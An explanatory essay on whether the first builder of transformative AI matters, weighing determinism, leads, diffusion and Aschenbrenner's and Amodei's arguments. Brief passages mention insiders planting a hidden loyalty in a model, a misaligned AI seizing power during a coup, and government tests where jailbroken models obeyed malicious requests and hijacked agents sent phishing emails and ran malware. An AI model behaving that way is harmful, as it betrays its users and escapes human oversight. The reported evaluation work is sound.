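# If transformative AI is inevitable, does it matter who builds it first?

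## Does inevitability make the first builder unimportant?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, for instance by doing nearly all the work that people now do. Some who expect it think someone will build it whatever anyone else decides, so it makes little difference which company or country gets there first. Others, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, think who builds it first could determine who holds power afterwards and how safe the technology is. Still others think the race to be first is the main danger.

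Many writers use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that matches people at most kinds of intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. A lead is the time between one developer or country reaching a level of capability and another reaching it, and a decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower every rival. Leads may grow through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. They shrink through diffusion, the spread of a technology to other developers, firms and countries. Lock-in is a state in which nobody can displace a ruler or a set of values any longer. AI is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and in that case it may not matter much who they were. Race framing describes AI development as a contest that one side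 must win.

The belief that nobody can prevent the technology is a form of technological determinism, the view that physics and incentives fix which technologies appear, and roughly when, whatever anyone chooses. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which draws on the political scientist Allan Dafoe, divides the strong form into two claims, that technology develops by its own internal logic and that it determines how society changes. One can accept the first claim and reject the second, and much of the confusion over who builds AI first comes from treating them as one.

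### The Mechanize argument

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes the fullest recent case for inevitability. Its authors founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate the whole economy. They consider whether their company should build agents that replace workers or tools that help them, and they think this choice is illusory. In their view, agents that replace workers will be more useful, so someone will build them, and the company can only choose whether to hurry the process along or wait for others to do it. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers delay the water but don't stop it from reaching the valley floor.

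The argument's first premise is that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could make a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses, or electric light before someone could generate electricity. These dependencies form a "tech tree" that people explore but did not design.

If the tree mostly determines what gets invented, different inventors should reach the same branch at about the same time, and they often do. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered how to smelt aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and running a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran a jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran one in April. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for both Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. The founders cite the sociologist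 Robert K. Merton, who thought that multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining. As an example from AI, they estimate that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020; OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

Societies that had no contact with each other have also developed similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigated fields, street grids, a concept of zero, currency, tax officials and a standing army in a civilization that had developed separately from his own for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They give the example of vertebrates and of squid and octopuses, which separately evolved similar camera-like eyes.

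Last, the founders answer the objection that people have turned technologies down. They say nuclear power is a poor test because coal, oil, gas and hydropower do the same job at nearly the same price. They consider nuclear weapons a better test because those have no close substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. The founders concede that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but they argue that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that it became feasible only about a generation ago. Their claim is therefore narrower than the image of the stream suggests, since it covers only technologies that offer quick and overwhelming advantages. They expect AI to be such a technology because a machine can in principle do any task. A vacuum cleaner still needs a person in the room, for example, but robots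 could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

Some of the history used to support inevitability is about the spread of technologies that already existed. Catholic monarchs failed to contain the printing press, Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery from leaving the country, and the United States failed in the 1990s to restrict strong encryption. These cases are good evidence about how technologies spread, and so about how long a lead lasts, but weaker evidence that the technologies had to be invented.

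In autumn 2026, AI systems provided another case of simultaneous discovery, when models from two rival companies refuted the same 27-year-old hypothesis as soon as they were good enough to do so. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. It concerns the problem of deciding whether any setting of a group of yes-or-no variables meets every condition on a list, where each condition involves three variables. They hypothesized that the time needed to solve the worst cases must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Voss (2026) reported in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that OpenAI and Anthropic each announced on 26 October 2026 that their models had refuted the hypothesis.

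This fits the tech tree well, but the two companies were less independent than Hall and Héroult, who worked on opposite sides of an ocean. OpenAI and Anthropic work in the same city, hire from the same pool of people and train their models on much of the same mathematics. The result also gave neither company anything it could use against the other. Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10000 variables, and Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's is just exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory. The episode is therefore evidence that leading developers' progress can be very closely matched, but not evidence about what happens when a discovery confers power.

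### Four claims that travel together

"It's inevitable" can mean at least four things:

- Someone will build transformative AI.
- It will arrive at about the same time whoever works on it.
- It will take much the same form.
- Power will end up distributed in much the same way.

Nearly everything in the founders' essay supports the claims about whether, when and in what form transformative AI will arrive. The founders say almost nothing about the distribution of power, beyond a few paragraphs on the medical and material benefits of full automation. Anyone who concludes from the essay that it doesn't matter who builds transformative AI first is adding a step that the founders don't argue for there.

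Several of their own examples make that step look doubtful. They write that a nation which declines to adopt AI will "quickly fall far behind the rest of the world". Refusing a technology is different from coming second in it, but they still concede that a country's position relative to the technology affects its power. Bell and Gray filed papers for almost the same telephone design on the same day, Bell's fifth and Gray's thirty-ninth. The telephone was clearly going to be invented without Bell, and he led by only hours, but he still got the patent and with it the legal right to keep others out. The comparison between Spain and the Aztecs is even stranger evidence that history comes out the same way, since Spain conquered the Aztecs within about two years of Cortés's arrival, even though the two civilizations had developed along similar lines.

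The history of nuclear weapons, the founders' preferred test case, also suggests that it mattered who built them first, at least in 1945. According to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the Second World War would surely have ended differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first, but it is less clear how much the order mattered for the Cold War that followed.

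People who think the builder matters a great deal often also believe that transformative AI is inevitable. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) criticizes essays by AI company leaders for treating AGI as the next stage of history and so leaving no room for slower or differently governed alternatives. Yet according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both maintain that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. The two beliefs are consistent, because if the technology is coming regardless, who builds it and how are among the few things left to influence. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that belief in a coming transformation itself creates pressure to be first. They trace the idea to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who by 1993 was citing the desire for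 competitive advantage as one of the forces that would bring about superintelligence.

### The founders' reasons for discounting particular actors

Besiroglu and Erdil had made the argument missing from the essay six months earlier, in an April 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Besiroglu expected the transformation to come through a great many organisations at once, and he expected economic forces to shape what they do far more than any one lab's preferences. Erdil thought lock-in was unlikely because nothing in the past resembles it. He allowed that some things, such as which languages and religions survive, do depend on what people did long ago. But he thought people's values in a thousand years would depend mostly on the economy and technology of the time.

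Patel offered the end of slavery as a counterexample to the determinist view, since British abolitionists had persuaded an empire to support abolition. Erdil answered that slavery ended because industrial economies made it inefficient, and noted that Russia abolished serfdom in the 1860s without British pressure. Patel then brought up Rome, which had both a mature economy and slavery on a huge scale. The Roman example is awkward for anyone who finds the determinist view reassuring, because if incentives determine outcomes, they can lead to terrible ones, and a person or institution able to resist them then becomes more valuable.

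Both founders also made their view conditional. Erdil agreed that if software alone could drive a sudden jump in AI capability, one person's idiosyncratic preferences might matter much more. Besiroglu agreed that the more concentrated development is, the more leverage there is in influencing it. Even if change is gradual, as they expected, Erdil thought some countries would pull ahead because their laws and culture let them use the new technology sooner, as Britain and the Netherlands did in the Industrial Revolution. He doubted only that a one-year lead would be enough to risk a war. The claim that actors matter little is therefore a forecast about how widely AI development will spread. It could be right, but the history of aluminium smelting isn't evidence for it, so it needs other support.

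### Replies to the essay

Luke Drago's reply, *Technocalvinism* (2025), disputes the claims about timing and form. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, a company that builds AI for individual users. He grants that inventions have prerequisites but denies that these settle the order in which people develop things at a given level of knowledge. He argues, for example, that nothing requires tools for cyberattack to come before tools for defence. The founders listed the wheel among the inventions that isolated societies share, but Drago answers that the peoples of Mesoamerica never made a cart, even though they put wheels on toys and built long paved roads.

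Drago's more useful example is renewable energy. Governments and investors saw the damage from fossil fuels, paid for solar and wind power while both were uncompetitive, and kept paying until costs fell. He wants the same for AI that extends what workers can do, and soon, because ordinary people can only fund that market while they still have wages. The founders can reply that they already exempt energy as a field with good substitutes. So the disagreement is about whether AI that assists people can stay competitive with AI that replaces them. Drago's argument relied partly on the weakness of autonomous agents in 2025, and agents have improved a good deal since.

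Drago also objects that nobody could refute the thesis, because its proponents can always say that a technology was built because it offered a decisive advantage, or wasn't built because it lacked one. This objection seems fair against the broad claim that the course of civilization is already fixed. It is weaker against the prediction about AI, because the founders say beforehand that the advantage will be cheap labour in every industry.

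Another weakness of reasoning from the historical record is that the record comes from divided societies, none of which could rely on the others to hold back. Humanity's ability to coordinate can change, and better institutions, or AI that helps people forecast and negotiate, might improve it. A civilization that could coordinate could choose which technologies to develop and in what order. But that kind of cooperation might take generations to build, and the founders' prediction could come true well before then.

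Keller's *Water Above the Ocean* is the most interesting reply on the question of who builds first, because Keller is a determinist too. Keller believes that the way a society produces its goods shapes how its rulers behave, and cites resource-rich states, whose governments tend to care more about controlling the resource than about treating people well. A government that no longer needs its citizens' labour might behave similarly. Keller's determinism resembles the founders', but Keller is alarmed where they are optimistic, and complains that they argue for determinism at length but devote only about a paragraph and a half to the good outcome. Keller argues that Britain was always going to lose its empire, yet Canada left slowly and peacefully while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Keller thinks AI will go better under liberal democracies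 with free elections.

The founders discuss the distribution of wealth most fully in a second essay, *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They accept that full automation could push wages below subsistence, but expect people to live well anyway on investments and government transfers. Social spending in developed countries has risen from under 10 per cent of GDP to between 15 and 35 per cent over about a century, and they expect it to keep rising. Their model is Qatar, where citizens make up about 6 per cent of the workforce, migrants do most of the work, and the minimum pension for citizens exceeds $5,700 a month. Drago replies that many other petrostates have treated their people badly.

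The founders call the risk of destitution small "at least for citizens of high-income democracies". If the good outcome depends on living under a government that already redistributes wealth, then it matters which governments end up controlling the wealth. That makes it harder to defend the claim that power will be distributed the same way regardless of who builds transformative AI first.

### A formula for the disagreement

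None of these writers uses it, but a rough formula keeps the disputes apart. Suppose someone is deciding whether to help developer A beat developer B. The gain, measured as a change in the chance of a good outcome, is about

p × L × D − R

where p is the rise in A's chance of being first, L is the chance that being first brings lasting influence, D is the difference between the chance of a good outcome under A and under B, and R is the risk that the extra racing adds. Take some invented numbers. The help raises A's chance of being first by 0.2, being first has a 0.5 chance of bringing lasting influence, and a good outcome is 0.3 more likely under A. The product is 0.03. If racing adds a risk of 0.02, the gain is 0.01, or one percentage point. If racing adds 0.04 instead, the same help does harm.

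The founders of Mechanize put L near zero, and probably D too, since they expect economic forces to push every developer the same way. Aschenbrenner puts L high, mainly for military reasons. Altman and Amodei put D high when A is in a democracy and B is not. Critics of racing think R outweighs the other terms. Someone can also accept large values for L and D but doubt that a particular policy changes p. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the more important AI is, the more it matters that the free world gets it first. But it finds the effect of safety rules on that race so small that even its direction is uncertain.

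The formula has no term for whether transformative AI will be built. Doubt about that would shrink the product, because who builds it first matters only if someone eventually builds it. Inevitability removes that doubt, so taken alone it makes the builder's identity matter more. A short lead, rapid spread of the technology, or strong similarity between the contenders could make it matter less, and each of those is a separate question of fact.

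The terms also affect one another. If Fisher and Severini are right about the pressure to be first, a developer that becomes convinced L is large will race harder, and so will its rivals, which raises R for everyone.

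## Would being first bring lasting power?

A developer that finished first could still gain little if everyone else caught up a few months later. The dispute over L, the chance that being first brings lasting influence, is largely about whether others would catch up that quickly.

### From a short lead to a decisive one

Aschenbrenner makes the military case in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best people and working day and night. A country that set them to work on weapons could complete a century of military development in less than ten years. He compares this to going from horses and trenches to tank armies in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and then to stealth aircraft and precision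 weapons. Robots would do the factory work, so the country could also build the new weapons in enormous numbers.

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show how much a gap in military technology can matter. He estimates that the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly matched or outnumbered the coalition in troops, tanks and artillery, and had had plenty of time to dig in. But the ground war lasted only 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to guided munitions, early stealth, and better sensors and tank sights, all of which the Iraqis could understand. He concludes that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive.

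How much a lead is worth depends on how much faster research goes. A century of progress in ten years is a tenfold speed-up, so a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary military progress, about what the coalition had. A three-month lead would equal only two and a half years, and research would have to go about 80 times faster than normal for it to equal 20. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months might still be enough if AI improves itself quickly, because the leader could go from roughly human-level systems to far superhuman ones in that time. Those systems might shut down a rival's forces by hacking before anyone had built a new army.

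He also thinks the advantage would defeat nuclear deterrents. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage warheads, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

Only some of these steps have evidence behind them. The Gulf War shows that a technological lead of decades can decide a campaign, although weeks of bombing had worn down the Iraqi army before the ground war began. The tenfold speed-up is an assumption. Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress, but he thinks a decisive advantage doesn't need godlike advances. The nuclear claim looks weakest. He lists ways to disarm a rival without considering what the rival would do in the meantime. The attack would also have to find nearly every warhead, because a few surviving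 submarines can still destroy cities. Even a crushing victory doesn't always bring lasting control; Saddam Hussein, for example, ruled Iraq for another 12 years after losing the Gulf War.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) questions whether better models are enough to produce better armies, since someone still has to design the drones, find the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and move the equipment to where the fighting is. Bauschard also asks what a country is supposed to lead in, by how much and for how long. A system that could attack American infrastructure in ways its defenders couldn't detect, counter or recover from would be a serious advantage, but a higher place on a general leaderboard might not be.

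### The entente and the two-year lead

Amodei's route to lasting power relies more on politics. In his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024), he proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one". To get it, the coalition would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would then use AI to achieve military superiority, and offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported its strategy for promoting democracy. More and more countries would join, until even the worst adversaries found it better to accept the bargain than to fight a superior opponent.

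*Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes Amodei as seeing "no strong reason" to believe AI will favour democracy by nature, so he wants democracies to set the terms on which it arrives. He hopes for an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently on top. The physicist Max Tegmark attacks the plan in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), mainly because he expects companies to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it, in which case democracies wouldn't hold the power they had won. 1991 is also an awkward example of lasting power, because the United States had no serious rival then, yet within 35 years Amodei's own company was warning that China might catch up in the most important technology of the day.

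Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives that warning and describes two scenarios for 2028, the year by which the company expects transformative AI to exist. In one, the United States closes the gaps in its export controls on AI chips and stops Chinese companies from copying American models, which are then 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, the government doesn't act, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

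Anthropic expects the lead to last because of computing power. A lab with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. As AI models take over more of the research, they help to build their own successors, speeding up this cycle. The company cites an analysis of chipmakers' plans that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Feith (2026), in testimony to the Senate banking committee, likewise called computing power the factor most likely to decide the contest.

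Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. The company expects a continuing contest over who has the best models, who puts them to use at home, who sells them to the rest of the world, and who stays politically stable through the economic upheaval. It thinks model quality matters most, but that China could make up for weaker models by using them more widely. In Anthropic's bad scenario, democracies develop the technology first but get no security advantage over China from it.

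A lead can compound without ending the contest only if it compounds slowly enough for a rival to catch up. On Anthropic's account, then, whether being first brings lasting power depends on how long the lead is and whether governments keep defending it, rather than being fixed by the technology. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and would gain from tighter controls on them, so its estimates of the lead are worth checking against other people's.

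### What the nuclear monopoly bought

Aschenbrenner and Amodei use nuclear history as a model. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country to have one until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. Those four years are probably the closest thing to a historical test of a decisive advantage.

The bomb helped end the war with Japan, and it may have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but it didn't give the United States control over its main rival. While only the Americans had the bomb, the Soviet Union rejected their 1946 plan to put atomic energy under international control, Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Stalin blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949.

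Part of the explanation is that the United States had only roughly a dozen bombs in 1947 and about 50 in 1948, which might not have been enough to stop the Soviet army from overrunning Europe. American leaders were also unwilling to start a war to keep their nuclear monopoly. And the lead was shorter than they expected. American intelligence analysts had thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but Soviet engineers got the design of the Nagasaki bomb from the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies, and copied it closely.

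Superintelligence might remove the first of these obstacles, since the robot factories Aschenbrenner describes would build more than a dozen bombs. But it wouldn't necessarily make a democracy willing to strike first, and it wouldn't keep out spies.

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use its lead to enforce safety rules on everyone else. He says it did this with nuclear weapons, by offering help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for a promise not to build bombs. But the United States built the lasting institutions after it had lost its nuclear monopoly, which doesn't fit the idea that they came from being first, though it was very powerful throughout. President Eisenhower launched the offer, "Atoms for Peace", in December 1953. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States negotiated with the Soviet Union, opened for signature in 1968, after five countries had tested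 bombs.

### Invention and adoption

Economic history also gives reasons to expect leads to fade. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, distinguishes a country's ability to make breakthroughs from its ability to spread them through its economy. He told the US Senate that the ability to spread them is often the better guide to long-run growth, and cited an estimate that 93 per cent of productivity growth in rich countries comes from knowledge that originated abroad. Observers who looked mainly at breakthroughs overrated the Soviet Union after the Second World War, because Soviet industry made poor use of its scientists' discoveries.

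One of the cases in Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is the second industrial revolution, in the decades before the First World War. Germany had the world's strongest chemical industry and made most synthetic dyes, but the United States became the leading industrial economy. Ding attributes this largely to machine tools, the powered lathes, milling machines and grinders that cut metal parts to precise sizes. British engineers had invented many of the early ones, but American manufacturers spread them furthest, from gunmaking to sewing machines, bicycles and cars. The United States trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, and common standards for parts such as screw threads let different firms' parts work together. It also had a huge home market and plenty of raw materials, so the case can't prove that adoption alone made the difference, but it does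 show that a country can become the leading industrial economy without having led in the most advanced science.

In his testimony Ding applied the same distinction to China. He sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a ranking of countries, by which of the two abilities they measured. China's average rank was 13.8 for making breakthroughs, close to the American 11.9, but 47.2 for spreading them, against 26.9 for the United States. In 2018 more than 85 per cent of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate. These figures are old now, and Anthropic fears the reverse, that China will adopt AI faster than the democracies do. If either Ding or Anthropic is right, the country with the first or best model could still lose the economic contest.

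Ding cautions that this applies less to military power, where the first country to have a weapon may gain more. Even there, an army that fields a new system first can take a long time to adopt it throughout its units. Ding also accepts that the pioneer of a technology often has a head start in adopting it. So the history is a good reason to doubt that the first builder of transformative AI would dominate the world economy, but a weaker reason to doubt Aschenbrenner's military scenario.

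### How far ahead the leaders are

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to around the end of 2025, every model at the top of that scale came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. That gap is much smaller than Ding and two colleagues had thought in 2023, when they wrote that Chinese language models were years behind.

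Estimates of the US lead over China in AI differ for 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In July the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which ranked third on one independent index, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). By October the state-run newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). But in late November *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on copying.

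These figures disagree partly because they use different units, and a gap of 3 per cent on a benchmark can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores are rising. They also disagree partly because of when the comparisons were made. The gap will look small just after a big Chinese release and large just after a big American one, so no two of these figures are enough to establish a trend. But the present gap is well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for by all of them.

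The gap between the leading American companies is smaller still. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index when it came out on 9 November 2026, five points above OpenAI's previous best. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points was about four months of progress. But on 17 November Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record, so Anthropic's public lead lasted about a week. OpenAI caught up that quickly because it already had its own model nearly ready.

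No single company's failure would take China out of the AI race. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. The first company to build transformative AI therefore seems likely to have only a very short lead over other companies. The first country's lead over other countries would probably be longer, though still a matter of months.

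Falling prices also help followers. Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, using a new capability costs less than a quarter as much after seven months and less than a hundredth as much after two years. A country two years behind could therefore afford to use the original breakthrough very widely. That matters a good deal for medicine or office work, but less in a conflict, where the leader would have something newer.

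### Whether self-improvement changes the pattern

Those who expect a lead to bring lasting power can reply that AI, unlike earlier technologies such as the atomic bomb, can help design its successors. A country that is ahead in AI can use its AI to build the next model, and so get further ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was playing a growing part in building its successors.

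The reply has some force, but engineers already use machine tools to make better machine tools and computers to design better chips, and leadership in both industries has still moved from country to country. People did most of the work in those cases, though, so they are weaker evidence if AI comes to do nearly all the work of improving AI.

A more serious difficulty is that rivals can copy what the loop produces. Aschenbrenner himself thinks the essential recipe for a better algorithm would fit into an hour-long phone call, and that a country that stole the weights of an automated researcher (the numbers that make up a trained model) could start its own cycle of self-improvement. When he wrote, he thought security at American labs was so poor that China could easily steal both. Chinese companies also learn from American models through distillation, which means training a model on another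 model's answers. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Anthropic blamed distillation for how quickly Chinese rivals were catching up.

Anthropic's argument relies heavily on chips because nobody can copy a data centre over the internet. Anthropic thinks the American advantage lies in computing power and that China is falling further behind. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, thought that China could make good enough chips and build power stations faster than the United States, so the American advantage lay mostly in secret algorithms. If he is right about chips and security stays poor, neither advantage lasts.

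Copying can limit how many months a follower lags behind, even as self-improvement widens the capability gap that each month represents. If the lag stays fixed, the gap in capability is roughly the lag multiplied by the speed of progress. At 14 index points a year, a seven-month lag is about eight points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If progress were three times as fast, the same lag would be about 25 points. Aschenbrenner's claim that a few months could be decisive therefore doesn't require the lag to grow, whereas Anthropic's claim that leads compound does.

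It would help most to know whether the gap between the leader and its followers widens, in both months and capability, as AI does more of the research. Followers should take longer and longer to match each new model if leads compound, but the lag should stay the same or shrink if diffusion is stronger.

The evidence so far is limited. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models whose weights anyone can download, the best of which are Chinese, trailed the best closed models by three months and about seven points. Its estimate for the first part of 2026 was four months and eight points. The gap widened, as it would if a lead compounds, but only very slightly, and before the acceleration Amodei describes. In Bloomberg's figures, the gap narrowed. Public scores also exclude whatever the leading labs are using internally, where a runaway lead would appear first.

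Policy makes comparisons between countries harder to interpret. If Chinese models do fall nine months behind, export controls and the crackdown on distillation could explain the gap without any compounding. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer separate what Chinese labs can do with their own chips, talent and data from what they get through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. Only a widening gap in what the labs can do with their own resources would be good evidence that the leader's research is compounding.

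Comparing American companies with each other avoids the effect of export controls, but staff and ideas move easily between them, which complicates the comparison. Anthropic and OpenAI were level in November, several months into the period in which Amodei says self-improvement took hold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published that month, he described a world in which "a sizable number of actors" can build powerful AI, and he called for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If those limits worked, they would also restrain the process most likely to turn a short lead into a lasting one.

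## Would a different first builder produce a different outcome?

Even if finishing first brought lasting power, the order would matter only if one builder would use that power better than another. D in the formula stands for that difference. The case for a large D rests mostly on what a dictatorship could do with AI when the builders are countries, and on differences in how carefully they build their models when they are companies.

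### Rulers who no longer need people

Dictators depend on soldiers and police who can refuse an order. In August 1991, hardliners trying to take over the Soviet Union wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament, but the officers refused, and the coup collapsed on its third day. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that this limits how cruel any autocracy can be, and that AI enforcers would remove the limit. He imagines armed drones following every citizen, software that reads all electronic communication and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, and chatbots that learn about people over years and gradually shape their opinions.

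In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner concludes that a dictatorship with superintelligence might never end. Past dictatorships always fell eventually, but he thinks superintelligence could remove nearly all the usual causes. For example, a robot army and police force that obeyed one person wouldn't stage a coup or join a revolt. Robots couldn't keep a ruler alive, although they could continue enforcing the ruler's wishes after death. They also might not save the regime from a stronger foreign power.

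Much of this danger doesn't depend on who is first. A dictatorship that got the same AI two years after the United States could still use it to repress its own people. Amodei accepts that even if several powers held each other in check, each could repress its own population, and he thinks this may be the default outcome in China. Being first adds the power to impose a system on other countries, or to stop them from imposing theirs. An American lead would therefore protect Chinese citizens only if the United States used it to restrain their government, which is part of the purpose of Amodei's entente.

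### Correcting mistakes

Aschenbrenner writes that he supports democracy "because I don't know what the right values are". He trusts experiment, competition and the correction of errors to improve on whatever values a society starts with, so his preference for democracies doesn't depend on their having better values. This is a stronger argument than national pride. Suppose two governments each have a 30 per cent chance of starting with a disastrous goal. If the first catches half of its mistakes and the second catches none, the first has a 15 per cent chance of ending up with that goal and the second still has a 30 per cent chance.

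Governments correct their mistakes because voters, judges, officials and soldiers can obstruct them, but AI could weaken all of these people, even in a democracy. Aschenbrenner concedes that anyone who holds superintelligence will be tempted to crush dissent. He hopes the American constitutional tradition will be enough to prevent this, but the Constitution's framers were designing a government that needed many people to do its work.

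Amodei ranks democracies that are strong in AI as his second biggest worry, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of other undemocratic countries with large data centres. He ranks AI companies fourth, and admits this is awkward to say because he runs one. Democracies have rules against turning their armies and spies on their own citizens, but he fears that governments could get round these rules with AI tools that need very few operators. For example, he thinks the US government could probably record every conversation held in public without breaking the constitution. Until now nobody could have sorted through so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out who was loyal. He would rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely, and he wants enough "fingers on the button" that a handful of people can't run a drone army by themselves.

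A company has no police force or legal authority, so many of the steps it would need to take to seize power would be illegal or at least look very suspicious. But it does have the models, the data centres, the expertise and daily contact with millions of users. A few insiders might also train a hidden loyalty into a model that a government later uses to control its weapons.

Anyone who attempted such a coup would have to trust the AI a lot, because most of the people who might have supervised it would refuse to help. That would give a misaligned AI an easy opportunity to take power for itself, so the risk of a human coup is hard to separate from the risk of an AI takeover.

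Nationality is therefore a crude guide to D. A democracy where courts and a legislature oversee the most powerful AI differs greatly from a dictatorship, but one where only a president or a chief executive controls it differs much less. Someone who wants the democratic lead to be worth having can work directly on oversight by courts and legislatures, whoever is ahead.

### Dangerous to whom?

The Current Affairs article *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* argues that Amodei judges governments by the wrong standard. Autocracy describes how a state treats its own people, but other countries need to know whether it will attack them. The article considers the United States far more dangerous to other countries than China, citing the Vietnam War, the overthrow of foreign governments, the wars that followed the 11 September attacks and the recent seizure of Venezuela's president.

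The objection shows that the error-correction argument is incomplete. Voters can punish a government for mistakes that hurt them, but the foreigners it bombs have no vote. Americans did turn against the wars in Vietnam and Iraq, but only after years of fighting and enormous numbers of deaths. Someone in Caracas could reasonably put D much lower than someone in Washington does, or even below zero.

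The magazine's confidence in China is harder to justify. China has behaved as it has while a stronger United States was there to deter it, and a decisive Chinese lead in AI would remove that restraint. Aschenbrenner points to China's declared aim of taking Taiwan. The distinction between domestic and foreign harm also leaves out the roughly one in six people who live in China, whose futures surely count towards a good outcome.

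### Measured differences between developers

The argument about companies is less political. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", as well as on the societies that govern it. He rejects the idea that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster. In his view, whether criminals can misuse a model depends on its safeguards, and whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei has an interest in believing this, since it is the reason he gives for founding Anthropic. But outsiders can check part of the claim by running the same tests on different companies' models.

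In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

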